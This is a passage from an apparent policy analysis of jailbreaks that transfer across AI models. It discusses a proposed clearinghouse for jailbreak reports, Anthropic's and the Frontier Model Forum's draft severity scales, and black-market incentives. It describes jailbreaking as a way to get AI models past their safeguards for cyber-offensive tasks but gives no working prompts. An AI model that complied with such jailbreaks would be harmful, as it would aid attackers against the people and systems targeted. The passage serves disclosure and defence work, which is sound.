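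In August 2026, they proposed an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would grade each report against a common standard and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once. Researchers would keep the details private for a limited period while the companies prepared fixes, then could publish their work and receive payment. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerability reports since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems into that centre's process.

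A clearinghouse would directly reduce the return on transferable prompts, because all companies could start working on a fix as soon as a prompt was reported for any one company's model. It would need strong security, since criminals would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks. It would also need companies to cooperate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that fear of lawsuits may discourage a company from acknowledging a report, because the written record could later help prove negligence. Notifying five companies would create five such records, which might make some of them reluctant to join.

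Under the proposal, the clearinghouse would also publish regular statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each company takes to fix them. If it added the number of companies affected by each reported jailbreak, outsiders could for the first time estimate transfer between deployed products with their filters in place.

### Severity scores

Companies with limited time have to decide which reports to fix first, and a jailbreak that works on many companies' products might seem an obvious priority. The severity scale that Anthropic proposed doesn't treat it as one. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on the draft on 3 July. It rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by adding up scores on four questions:

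- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The second question, which Anthropic also calls universality, is about the range of tasks a jailbreak unlocks, not the range of models it works on. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models gets the same breadth score as one that works only on Claude if both unlock the same tasks. Assessors can raise the final rating for other reasons, such as a jailbreak combining dangerously with other known ones. Anthropic's list of example reasons doesn't mention reach across models, but it isn't meant to be complete.

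Answering the first question requires the same subtraction as the payoff formula, where the value of a success is what the target adds to an attacker's other options. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would rate as severe if it led a model to discover the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

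This causes a problem when prompts transfer. Suppose one prompt unlocks the same dangerous skill in two companies' models. If an assessor scores each model by treating the other as a tool the attacker already has, they could conclude that jailbreaking either one adds little. Each company would then receive a low score for a prompt that exposes them both. Assessors could avoid this by comparing what the attacker can do with and without the prompt, across all the models it works on.

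How much a jailbreak's score should rise because it works on more models depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic intends each level of its scale to be several times as serious as the one below, so if the harm adds up across targets, a jailbreak that works on five similar products might deserve a score about one level higher. If the attacker wants a single piece of information, the other four models are mostly useful as backups in case the first provider blocks the prompt.

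The Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks in November 2026, based on the system that security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. Ferreira reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. It is unclear from those headings whether transfer between models counts, because "scope" could equally mean the number of models affected or, like "breadth" in Anthropic's draft, the range of harmful tasks. An industry group is well placed to score transfer, because its members could test a reported prompt on one another's products.

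### What criminals earn

None of these competitions or case reports records what a criminal earned from a transferred prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether any of those prompts came from another model, how many targets the attackers tried or what the successes were worth.

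Black-market prices for jailbreaks would be more useful evidence of attackers' returns than prize money, because competitions pay for breaking a simulated agent and a criminal needs a real one with something worth stealing. Anthropic has warned that researchers may sell jailbreaks to criminals if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them. If buyers paid three times as much for a prompt that works on five companies' models as for a similar prompt that works on one, the difference would roughly measure what they expect to gain from transfer.
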